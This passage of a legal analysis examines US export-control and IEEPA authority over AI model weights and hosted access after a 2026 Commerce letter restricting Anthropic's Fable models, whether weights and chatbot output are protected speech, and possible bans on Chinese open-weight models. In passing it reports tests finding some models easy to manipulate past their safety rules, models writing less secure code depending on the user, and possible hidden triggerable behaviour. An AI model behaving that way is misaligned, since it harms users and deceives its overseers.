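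Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, used Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June, while the restrictions were still in force, it asked a federal court in Washington to set the letter aside. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* quotes the complaint, which called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared the government could do the same to another developer.

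Legion alleged that the letter exceeded ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also invoked the exception for informational materials. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that the company had voluntarily dropped its claims. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore ended without a ruling on whether the letter was lawful or whether a model or its answers are informational materials.

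Legion would have faced a difficulty that the TikTok plaintiffs did not, because Congress exempted Commerce's functions under ECRA from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that let judges set aside unreasonable or poorly explained decisions. A plaintiff can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials plainly exceeded the statute. FedEx made the latter argument against penalties for unknowingly helping customers break export rules. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed to hear the claim but rejected it, and described the test as very demanding. Under that test, a developer has little chance by arguing only that Commerce made a bad choice, but a better chance if words in the statute forbid that choice.

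### Whether using a model is exporting it

The EAR define an export as sending an item out of the United States. They also treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Fable customer receives answers over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers, so the letter had to treat access itself as an export or a release.

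BIS had taken a different view of cloud services for years. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the BIS website and that companies have relied on them widely. Harvard Law Review points out that when BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it also explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. An agency normally has to give a reason for abandoning a settled position, but that duty comes from the Administrative Procedure Act and so may not bind Commerce here.

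Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would change the position by letting BIS control remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS needed new authority to do what the letter did. A pending bill is fairly weak evidence of what existing law means, since its sponsors may only want to remove doubt. The advisory opinions are better evidence because BIS wrote them.

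The government's most promising argument is that access to a model eventually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review responds that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not count giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. This comparison helps customers in the United States more than those abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. Even so, distillation produces a different model with its own weights, and most customers never attempt it.

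Commerce could instead have treated individual answers as the export. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might qualify. Those answers leave the server, so the problem of release would not arise. But the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and it did not identify a controlled item that the answers would help anyone make. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign use would also need the justification that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

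The letter had a stronger legal basis as applied to foreign employees who handle the weights. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both regard weights as the part of a model most likely to count as technology. A control on weights alone would have let ordinary customers keep their service, but it might have barred some of the engineers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

### What export law offers in place of the exception

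Most of ECRA has no equivalent of IEEPA's exception for information. If Commerce lawfully requires a licence for a closed weights file, the developer usually cannot avoid the requirement by arguing that the file is information, because the EAR define technology as information. Export controls ordinarily cover blueprints, formulas and engineering instructions.

The EAR exclude material that is already public. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published" when its owner makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example on an open website or in a public library. A related provision excludes most basic research whose results the researchers intend to publish.

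These exclusions and the exception protect different things. A consultant who sells a finished, confidential market report to one foreign client can invoke the exception, at least if the report counts as information, but the report is not "published" under the EAR. Harvard Law Review suggests that section 734.7 gave Anthropic a plausible defence because Fable was so widely used. That seems doubtful because, although hundreds of millions of people may have used the service, none could download the model, and a company does not publish a program by letting the public use it.

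Commerce may not use ECRA's emerging-technology subsection, which the letter cites, to control the export of technology described in IEEPA's list of exceptions. Legion's reliance on informational materials is therefore less misplaced than it first appears. If a model or its answers are informational materials, the emerging-technology ground might fail under ECRA itself, and a plaintiff could present this limit as the kind of explicit prohibition that courts still enforce. Commerce would then rely on the military-intelligence ground, which does not depend on that subsection.

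The government would also argue that the export was controlled for other reasons and so never fell within the exception. That defence depends on the limit Judge Patel applied to Bernstein's encryption program.

### The "otherwise controlled" limit

The sentence applies only to exports, so it cannot remove protection from anything an American imports. It withdraws the exception from exports that are "otherwise controlled for export" under section 5 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which dealt with national security, or section 6, which dealt with foreign policy. Section 6 controls count only to the extent that they promote American policies against terrorism or the spread of weapons. The sentence also contains the Espionage Act exclusion that the government tried to use in the TikTok cases.

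OFAC's Iran rules deny the exemption to exports of any software "subject to" the EAR. That phrase covers nearly all American software that is not publicly available, including a simple accounting program that Commerce lets companies send almost anywhere without a licence. The statute excludes only exports controlled for particular reasons, so OFAC's rules exclude much more than Congress did. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept OFAC's broader exclusion.

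OFAC's wording may not cover weights, because BIS classified them as technology rather than software. A developer sued under the Iran rules could cite the government's own classification. That classification makes sense, since the EAR define software in terms of programs, which are sequences of instructions, and a weights file contains none. The government would have to argue that OFAC used "software" more loosely, or rely on the statute's limit instead.

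In 2018 Congress repealed almost all of the 1979 act, including sections 5 and 6, and enacted ECRA in its place. It did not amend the sentence in IEEPA that refers to those sections, so lawyers can now read the reference in several ways.

On one reading, the limit has lapsed because no export can be controlled under a section that no longer exists, so only the Espionage Act part of the sentence still has any effect. In 2018 Congress redirected statutory references to the section 6 list of state sponsors of terrorism to ECRA, which suggests that it knew how to update a reference when it wanted to. This reading would also do limited damage to export control, because Commerce can require licences under ECRA whether or not the exception applies to IEEPA.

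The limit now refers to ECRA. ECRA continues the earlier system of controls, run by the same bureau under the same regulations, and it kept existing rules in force. Congress was strengthening export controls in 2018, so it probably did not mean to enlarge an exception to the president's emergency powers without saying so. Patel was similarly practical in 1997 when she refused to freeze the list of controlled items as it stood in April 1994.

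**The limit covers only controls that predate the repeal.** In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a law that refers to another by section number usually adopts the cited text as it stood when Congress wrote the reference. A later repeal would leave the adopted text in place. Items that Commerce controlled for the relevant reasons before the repeal, such as certain encryption products, could therefore remain outside the exception. Model weights could not, because no control entry for them existed in 2018.

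The first reading follows the words most closely, and the second fits best with how the system works. The third is a possible compromise but would leave judges applying a list that grows more outdated every year. OFAC's standard definition does not resolve the question because it still cites the 1979 act. A judge who feared a gap in national security law would lean toward the second reading. The government could add that Commerce's controls, unlike those in Bernstein's case, do not depend on IEEPA, so the president would not be using IEEPA to expand his own powers under it.

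### Closed and published weights

Suppose Commerce, citing national security, required a licence under ECRA to export closed weights above some threshold. If the exception's limit refers to ECRA, those exports would be "otherwise controlled", and the exception would not protect them even if a court held that weights are information. The president could then also use IEEPA, with its wider powers over payments, loans and foreign-owned property. If the limit has lapsed, the developer would still need a licence, but the government would have to overcome the exception to block the same export under IEEPA.

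The limit covers foreign policy controls only if they serve the two named policies, so a licence requirement meant to protect American companies from foreign competition, or to gain leverage in trade talks, should not remove the exception. The June letter cited national security technology and military intelligence, which come much closer to what section 5 covered. A letter to one company is also an awkward basis for the limit because Commerce can withdraw it in days, as it did with Anthropic, and the developer's rights under IEEPA would change each time Commerce issued or withdrew one.

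The government's argument is harder to make for hosted access. The limit concerns the particular export, and a foreign customer receives the model's answers but not its weights. A control on the weights file would not make each answer a controlled export. The government would need to establish the letter's theory that access is itself an export, or control specific kinds of answers as technology.

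Published weights are not subject to the EAR. Commerce cannot reach them through an "is informed" letter of the kind it sent Anthropic, because section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR. For the same reason, the weights cannot be "otherwise controlled" under those regulations, so publication also preserves whatever protection IEEPA's exception gives. A developer with identical files on a private server and a public one could need a licence to send the private copy abroad but not the public copy.

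That position depends on a regulation, which Commerce can change. The department already has special rules for published encryption software and ready-to-print gun files, and it could write another for weights trained above a threshold. ECRA would not require it to consult the public first. Commerce could then require a licence for published weights, and a developer would have to argue that publishing them is speech.

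## Publishing and importing open model weights

Lawyers have argued since 2024 over whether publishing model weights is speech, and no appeals court appears to have decided the question. The answer matters most to American developers, because only a regulation keeps the weights they publish outside export control. Americans who download weights from a Chinese laboratory depend on it less, because IEEPA's informational materials exception protects imports more fully than exports.

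### Weights as a record of human language

In early 2024 the Commerce Department asked for public comments on open-weight models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, replied that the First Amendment probably protects the software around a model, since people write it as source code. It was more cautious about the weights, which it compared to a very complex machine-readable database of the connections between fragments of words. The group accepted that people's inability to read the weights might matter, because judges in the encryption cases had relied on programmers' ability to read code.

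The group still thought weights were arguably more expressive than an encryption program. They reflect the characteristics of a vast amount of human writing and imagery, and anyone who runs them gets text or pictures. Because this argument relies on the public's right to receive information, neither the developer nor the machine needs to count as a speaker. But the argument mainly shows the value of using a model, and people can use many models without having the weights.

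EFF also defended access to models in criticising Commerce's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic. It argued that freedom of expression requires access to such tools, though it acknowledged that AI models "raise new questions". EFF also suspected that the restrictions were retaliatory. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans, and a court blocked the sanctions. If a president used a halt order to punish a laboratory for criticising the government, the laboratory could bring a separate claim without proving that weights are speech, because its criticism is clearly speech.

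In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, the lawyer Paradis (2024) made the broadest claim for protection. He separated a model's algorithms from its weights. Algorithms are instructions, and courts have let the government restrict instructions for making drugs or evading taxes under intermediate scrutiny. A language model's weights are data that encode a large body of speech, so he would apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at them. He excluded models of protein folding or Go, which he thought should have whatever protection scientific data has.

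Paradis also relied on the judgement that goes into choosing a model's training text. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive. Paradis pointed out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC. The comparison with an anthology or a news feed is imperfect, because readers of those can see what the editor chose, while a model's users receive new text and usually cannot tell which sources shaped it.

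Even if weights are speech, courts would not automatically apply strict scrutiny, because the test depends on the government's reason for the rule. Paradis compared limits on a language model's size to laws regulating an image's resolution or a piece of music's tone, which he thought would face strict scrutiny. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld New York's control of the sound at Central Park concerts under a more lenient test, because the city was concerned about noise, not the music's message. A limit on models above some amount of computing power could be upheld for the same reason. Paradis's theory would help a developer more against a rule on what a model may learn or which opinions it may express, and he noted that Chinese regulators already review training data for that purpose.

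### Weights as instructions

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, starts from how people use weights. He thinks that code is speech when people use it much as they use other language, and that weights mainly determine how a machine responds to an input. To show the difference, he sets a few lines of Python beside a list of weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the program, but a skilled engineer cannot say what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it by computer.

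Rozenshtein borrowed a padlock example from the law professor Orin Kerr, whose bank robbery example Judge Krause later used in the New Jersey gun-file case. The best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the lock and let him take it apart, but that does not make the padlock speech, since every object conveys information about itself. Rozenshtein also considered the objection that weights resemble scientific data, such as raw seismograph output, which is equally hard to read. He answered that people use seismograph output to learn about the earth, but mostly use weights to make a computer do something.

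Rozenshtein allowed two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, though the government would still win if it met intermediate scrutiny. A ban might also violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. He thought this second exception would rarely matter because most people use models that companies host, but that reasoning fails if a halt order also shuts down the hosted services.

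He had also argued, with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, that nobody writes weights, since a machine produces them. Paradis replied that people direct what the machine learns. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a rule against transmitting weights with dangerous capabilities targets what the weights do, and that courts have upheld such rules even for source code, as the Second Circuit did for the DVD program. A government lawyer would probably lead with this argument, because it works even if the judge thinks weights are partly speech.

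Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also classify sharing weights as conduct, because people do not use weights as a medium of communication. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that may be stolen. That has little bearing on whether weights are speech, since an unreleased film is also worth stealing. Their claim that people do not use weights to communicate is partly factual, and under Krause's test a developer could try to rebut it with testimony.

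Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reverse Paradis's ranking, arguing that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They cite the Ninth Circuit's withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion as rejecting protection for object code, but Judge Fletcher had expressly left that question open, and the Second Circuit later accepted that programmers communicate in object code. Their conclusion does not depend on this point, because they argue that even if weights are speech, a court would probably allow a licensing system with adequate procedures. They also think the major questions doctrine would require Congress to create that system. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents the work as a starting point.

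### A 140-gigabyte file

If an American company posts a language model with 70 billion two-byte weights, the download is about 140 gigabytes. It contains the weights as tables of numbers, a settings file, a vocabulary list, and usually a licence and a description of the model. A person can read everything but the tables, which would convey almost nothing and fill 70 million pages at a thousand numbers per page.

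People cannot read a music file either, but the First Amendment protects recorded music because of what listeners hear when a machine plays it. Paradis is therefore right that a file can carry speech even if only a machine can decode it. Judges once gave readability more weight in copyright law. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of a song because people could not read it as musical notation. Congress gave composers rights over such rolls the next year.

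But a music player reproduces a performance that someone recorded, while a model's answer depends on the question and may be unlike anything its developer had in mind. A video game is a closer comparison, since each player's choices affect what appears on the screen. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games are protected speech. Writers and artists still create a game's characters and story, though, and a company that trained a model to play a fictional character could claim a similar creative role. That claim would be weak for a general model that people download to write software or analyse spreadsheets.

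Researchers communicate through weights. In 2022 a team at MIT and elsewhere altered one table of weights in a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and other scientists could test the method on the same public model. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, which let outsiders study the safety of a system close to the most advanced ones. Hosted access does not allow such work, because scientists have to measure and change the weights directly. A researcher who posts an altered file with a paper is showing colleagues a result, which they examine with software much as astronomers examine telescope data.

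Kerr's padlock example is still a problem for the researcher, because a locksmith could also send a lock to a colleague to prove a point. The researcher would answer that her colleagues expect to receive weights as evidence for a scientific claim, whereas people buy padlocks to lock things. The *Vartuli* decision on trading software supports her, since it allowed the same program to be speech for some customers and not for others. On that approach, a laboratory's research release would have more protection than its commercial product.

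But when a researcher posts the file publicly, people who want to misuse the model can download it as well as colleagues, and they can remove safety filters that run alongside it. For that reason, a court that found some expression in a research release would probably follow *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban aimed at the file's capabilities.

The result would then depend on whether the government could show that the ban would prevent real harm, as *Junger* requires. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued in 2024 that foreigners could already obtain open models from China, France and the United Arab Emirates, so heavy restrictions on American releases were unlikely to work. That objection is strong when the American model is weaker than foreign models already online, but it doesn't apply to the first public release of a model stronger than any of them.

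### Licensing before the courts decide

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Center for Democracy & Technology had recommended the protections that Judge Patel found missing from the encryption rules, such as a firm deadline for each decision. These would burden the government less than having a court strike down the whole system. They would also help developers whose weights turned out not to be speech, since an official could not delay a release indefinitely.

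A time limit would be the hardest protection to provide. Officials may not know after 30 days whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid, and the rule must specify what happens if they have not finished. Making the developer keep waiting would leave the limit with little effect, but the government cannot undo a release once it lets the developer publish. Congress could instead require developers to notify the government and give it their test results before publishing, without requiring them to get permission. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that judges might treat even this as an informal prior restraint, though they might also accept it as necessary for warning the government of serious risks.

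Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *Learning Resources* and *Loper Bright* make it harder for a president or an agency to find new powers in old statutes. *TikTok v. Garland* gives Congress more room, at least where it acts for reasons other than suppressing speech. Together, these decisions favour a new statute over an emergency order.

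Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced such a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. According to thezvi's newsletter post *AI #179 Part 2*, it would create an emergency shutdown authority and require licences only from companies with very large revenues and AI spending. An order under the act would not depend on IEEPA, so a developer challenging it would have to rely on the Constitution.

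### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

American companies increasingly build products on Chinese open-weight models, such as those from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights. It cites tests in which these models were much easier than American ones to manipulate into ignoring their safety rules, and in which several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. The institute also objects that the models' developers are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules.

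In July the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, according to Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt. He traced the idea to talk of fighting Chinese AI after Kimi drew attention, and thought its supporters were repeating the arguments for the TikTok ban. Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed days later, after news coverage of their absence.

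Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* reported that nearly 150 companies signed. They also defended distillation. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive rejected a ban but wanted controls on chips, mandatory safety testing and action against distillation. The editorial argued that those measures would favour companies that already own the most computing power. It supported open models but conceded that nobody can recall published weights or add safeguards to them later.

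Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposed export controls that fail to achieve their aims, partly because open models soon catch up with the leading models and are becoming commodities. It also argued that companies providing access to models are often best placed to detect abuse. This is reasonable for hosted models, but no provider monitors people who run downloaded weights on their own machines.

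### Which law could stop a download

Commerce could not use the export controls it used against Anthropic to stop an American from downloading a file from China, because ECRA regulates exports and later transfers. In a 2015 case under ordinary import law, a federal appeals court held that the International Trade Commission could not block digital models of teeth sent electronically from Pakistan to a Texas maker of dental aligners, because the statute covered imported "articles" and the court read that word to mean physical things. Lawyers would make the same objection if the president used another trade statute that refers to articles.

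That leaves IEEPA as the most likely basis for an order. Trump used the May 2019 emergency over foreign communications technology against TikTok and WeChat, and the same emergency supports Commerce rules that already cover AI. In June 2024 Commerce used those rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans or updating it. Kaspersky soon closed its American business, and no court decided whether the exception protected the software. Commerce left the company's purely informational and educational services out of the ban, which suggests that officials took the distinction seriously.

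A government lawyer would cite Kaspersky as an example of a ban on finished foreign software. But antivirus software has wide access to a customer's computer and depends on regular updates from the company, so the government was restricting the company's continuing relationship with its customers. A weights file can run on a machine with no internet connection, and it is updated only if the user downloads a new one.

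Congress could avoid IEEPA by passing a separate import ban. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China, but Congress did not pass it. Only the First Amendment would limit such a ban. The Chinese laboratory could not normally invoke it, but an American who wanted the file could. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The post office had held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont. The decision would help American users of Chinese weights if they could persuade a court that weights carry speech.

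### Why the exception is strongest for imports

Suppose the president uses the 2019 emergency to forbid Americans to download Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Several arguments that have defeated or weakened other claims to the informational materials exception would fail here.

The "fully created" rule would probably not apply, because Moonshot finished the model before any American asked for it and offered everyone the same file. The government would have an argument only under the broader reading of *Amirnazmi*, which treats interactive programs as unfinished. If the download is free, the usual reason for the rule also does not apply, since no American money reaches the foreign producer.

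The "otherwise controlled" limit would not apply to imports either, since it covers only exports, as does the Espionage Act exclusion in the same sentence. It is uncertain whether the limit survived the 2018 repeal of the export statute, but that does not matter for imports. Commerce could put every advanced model on its control list without weakening the exception for a file arriving from Beijing.

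American publishers are in a weaker position. If Commerce began to control published weights, and if the limit now refers to ECRA, they could lose the exception's protection as well. A president might then be able to stop an American company from publishing a model but have no power under IEEPA to stop Americans from downloading a comparable one from China.

Judges deciding whether to block an order temporarily might also treat the two cases differently. The Fifth Circuit refused to help the gun-file publisher because nobody can undo a release. That reason has little force when an American wants to download Kimi K3. The model is already available around the world, so an injunction in the downloader's favour would release nothing new. The government would have to show that more Americans having the file would cause harm.

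The government would still have a serious argument that weights are not information. It could use the Justice Department's 2025 definition or argue more narrowly that a file useful only to a machine does not inform anyone. A judge who accepted either argument would not need to consider the advantages of an import case. The developer of a Chinese model would therefore benefit from finding American plaintiffs who study its weights and publish what they learn, as well as companies that use the model as a product.

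### Propaganda and insecure code

The government's stated reason for banning Chinese weights would affect how a court rules, especially under the purpose test that Judge Nichols adopted in the TikTok case. If officials said that Kimi K3 spreads the Chinese government's views, they would be targeting information. They would also weaken their claim that weights express nothing, because propaganda expresses ideas.

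If officials said that the model writes insecure code or contains hidden behaviour that an attacker could trigger, their purpose would concern the model's function, which would help them under Nichols's test. They would need evidence about that particular model. The tests the Manhattan Institute cites found problems in several Chinese models, but that would not justify banning all Chinese models.

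The concern about personal data that persuaded the Supreme Court in *TikTok v. Garland* largely disappears when people run the weights on their own machines, because the laboratory receives none of their questions. That concern would support restrictions on Moonshot's own online service, which does receive them. A law modelled on the TikTok act would also work badly for published weights. Selling the company would not alter the copies people already have, so Congress could not offer a sale as an alternative to a ban.

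### Hosting and use inside the United States

The exception protects importation, but the government could try to restrict what happens afterwards. Most people cannot run a very large model themselves. The Manhattan Institute notes that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, can offer any model whose weights are public. An order could allow downloads but forbid those companies to serve Chinese models to American customers.

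Those companies would say that the order indirectly prohibits imports, since few Americans would import a file that nobody may host. Judge Beetlestone's effects test would support them, as would Judge Ryskamp's view in the Cuban painting case that the government may not control the later sale of protected imports. The government could reply that a model's answers, unlike TikTok's videos, cross no border when they go from a data centre in Oregon to a customer in Ohio. This argument is better than any the government has against the download itself.

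The government would also have to show that a foreigner still has an interest in the American copy. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it, so the company keeps little more than any copyright it may have in the weights. A laboratory that sets conditions on commercial use keeps a clearer interest, which gives the president a clearer basis for an order. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and thinks export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

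An order against "Chinese models" would also be hard to apply to modified copies. American companies can fine-tune Chinese models on their own data and sell the results under their own names, and some combine several models into one. The order would have to specify how much change makes a model American.

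## Whether AI output is protected speech

A developer who cannot persuade a judge that weights are speech may have more success arguing that a model's answers are. Anyone can read the answers, so the main objection to protecting weights and object code does not apply. But no person wrote them, and in the best-known case on the question, a Florida judge declined to decide whether that matters. No appeals court appears to have decided it since.

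### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app where people chat with AI characters that imitate fictional figures, celebrities or professionals. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023, mostly to talk to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to the app, grew withdrawn and did not understand that the characters were not real. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with one of the characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her lawyers describe the suit as the first against an AI chatbot company over a death (Tech Justice Law Project, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*).

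The company answered that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the characters' words were speech that its users had a right to receive. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the company could assert its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men the law barred her from serving. But she let most of the suit proceed because the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

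The defendants compared chatbots to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected. The Court protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and Conway required the defendants to show that a chatbot's output was expressive in a comparable way. She was "not prepared" "at this stage" to hold that it was. The company could still try again with evidence about how its model worked.

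Conway also separated the app's content from its design. Garcia could bring product-defect claims over defects in the app itself, such as its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas it expressed. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls that distinction illusory, since nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction would be little use to a government that shut a chatbot down, because a shutdown stops all of its output, whatever is wrong with the design.

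Goldman also thought it plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech. He thought the real question was who is speaking, which the defendants had avoided by relying on their users' rights. He could see why, since a company that claims the words as its own may find it harder to deny liability for defamation. A developer fighting a halt order would have the same problem, because if it argued that its model's answers were its own expression, people harmed by those answers could quote the brief in their own lawsuits.

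The defendants sought an immediate appeal. CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supported the request. The free speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) also supported it, arguing that Conway had been wrong to rely on a separate opinion by Justice Barrett. The parties later settled, reportedly along with those in similar suits in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to the blogger midwesterncitizen in *When Chatbots Talk*. Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's interim ruling, which other judges may follow or ignore.

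### Suits and statutes since Garcia

The next ruling may come from another Florida court. Survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and relatives of the victims, are suing OpenAI. One widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Capriel, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, October 2026). OpenAI replies that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). In late November the company was asking the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

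If the answers were mostly factual, the closest comparison is a reference book. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because authors might stop writing about anything risky. But the same opinion treated aeronautical charts as products and suggested that software that doesn't work as designed might be a product too. Judge Krause later used the chart comparison against the gun-file publishers.

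California's Senate Bill 1119, whose main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027, regulates what chatbots say to minors. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent output that encourages suicide, claims to be human or flatters a minor excessively. FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* criticises the law. A court could hardly describe the flattery rule as a design rule, so a challenge might force a judge to decide whether AI output is protected speech, the question Conway postponed.

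### The developer's editorial choices

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media companies could remove, rank or label posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. The Court's statement that curating other people's speech is expressive was therefore guidance for those courts. Paradis applied that statement to training data. The majority did not address feeds that respond solely to how users behave online.

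Justice Barrett agreed but wrote separately about cases in which a human choice is harder to find. If a platform's owner designs an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm carries out the owner's decision. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts he will like, or a case in which the owner tells an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and relies on the model to identify them. She raised these doubts as questions and left them unanswered. Conway thought a chatbot's output looked more like the cases Barrett doubted.

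Barthold (2026), of the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, complains in *AI + 1A* that judges have treated Barrett's questions as conclusions. He makes the fullest case for protection. A developer chooses the training text, sets the goals for later training and decides what the model should refuse. When Google's image generator produced Asian Vikings and Black Nazis in early 2024, critics blamed Google, which soon corrected it. Barthold argues that nobody would have cared unless they saw the pictures as expressing views that Google controlled.

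He also denies that the law requires a human choice behind each output. He points to *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade who let in almost anyone and did not edit the marchers' messages, and to Jackson Pollock, who did not decide where every drop of paint would land. Both comparisons are incomplete, because the parade's organisers were defending their refusal to admit one particular group and Pollock could look at a canvas before he sold it, while a developer sees almost none of the answers its model gives to customers.

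The case against protection starts from that distance. A Lawfare article argues that companies design general models to produce nearly anything, including statements that neither the company nor the user knows or believes. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing, or name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at the company disagrees. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the article, had defended the position at greater length in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. The Lawfare article still accepts that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

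A recent case about social media feeds gives some support to the government's argument that AI output is not protected speech. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila in San Jose declined to block a California law that restricts algorithmic feeds for minors. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains that he saw the feeds as promoting users' speech, not the platforms', and compared them to a mirror of each user's interests. A chatbot's answer also depends on what the user asks. But a feed contains posts by real people, whose speech the First Amendment protects even if the ranking is unprotected, while a chatbot's answer may be no one's expression if it is not the developer's.

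Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticized Davila's ruling for protecting a platform's decisions to block posts but not its decisions to recommend them. Applied to chatbots, that distinction would protect refusals better than answers, which seems roughly right under *Moody*. An order requiring a model to tell racist jokes would override its developer's specific choice to train it to decline them, while an order against models that can break into computer networks would not be aimed at the developer's views. That second order would stop the model's refusals along with its other output, but a judge would probably treat this as an incidental burden and apply intermediate scrutiny.

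### The user's own speech

A campaigner who uses a model to draft a leaflet, then corrects it and hands it out, is still speaking. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with models, but that it gives a model no rights as a speaker. Lawfare partly agrees, describing general AI systems as tools for composing and refining human expression, but in its view the First Amendment protects such tools less strongly than it protects speech.

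The campaigner's claim is harder to make because a halt would not forbid her leaflet. She could write it herself or use an older model. The WeChat users won their injunction partly because they could show they had no practical substitute, and users of an AI model would need similar evidence. Someone who relies on a model to turn fragments into sentences because a stroke damaged her speech would have a much stronger claim than an office worker who wants to write emails faster.

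People also use models for things that are not speech. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* uses the *O'Brien* case to separate AI that informs people from AI that acts for them, for example by finding and buying a pair of trainers. An order that stopped models from taking actions but let them keep answering questions would therefore be easier to defend, if providers could separate the two functions. The same system can switch between them within one task.

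### The listener's right to receive ideas

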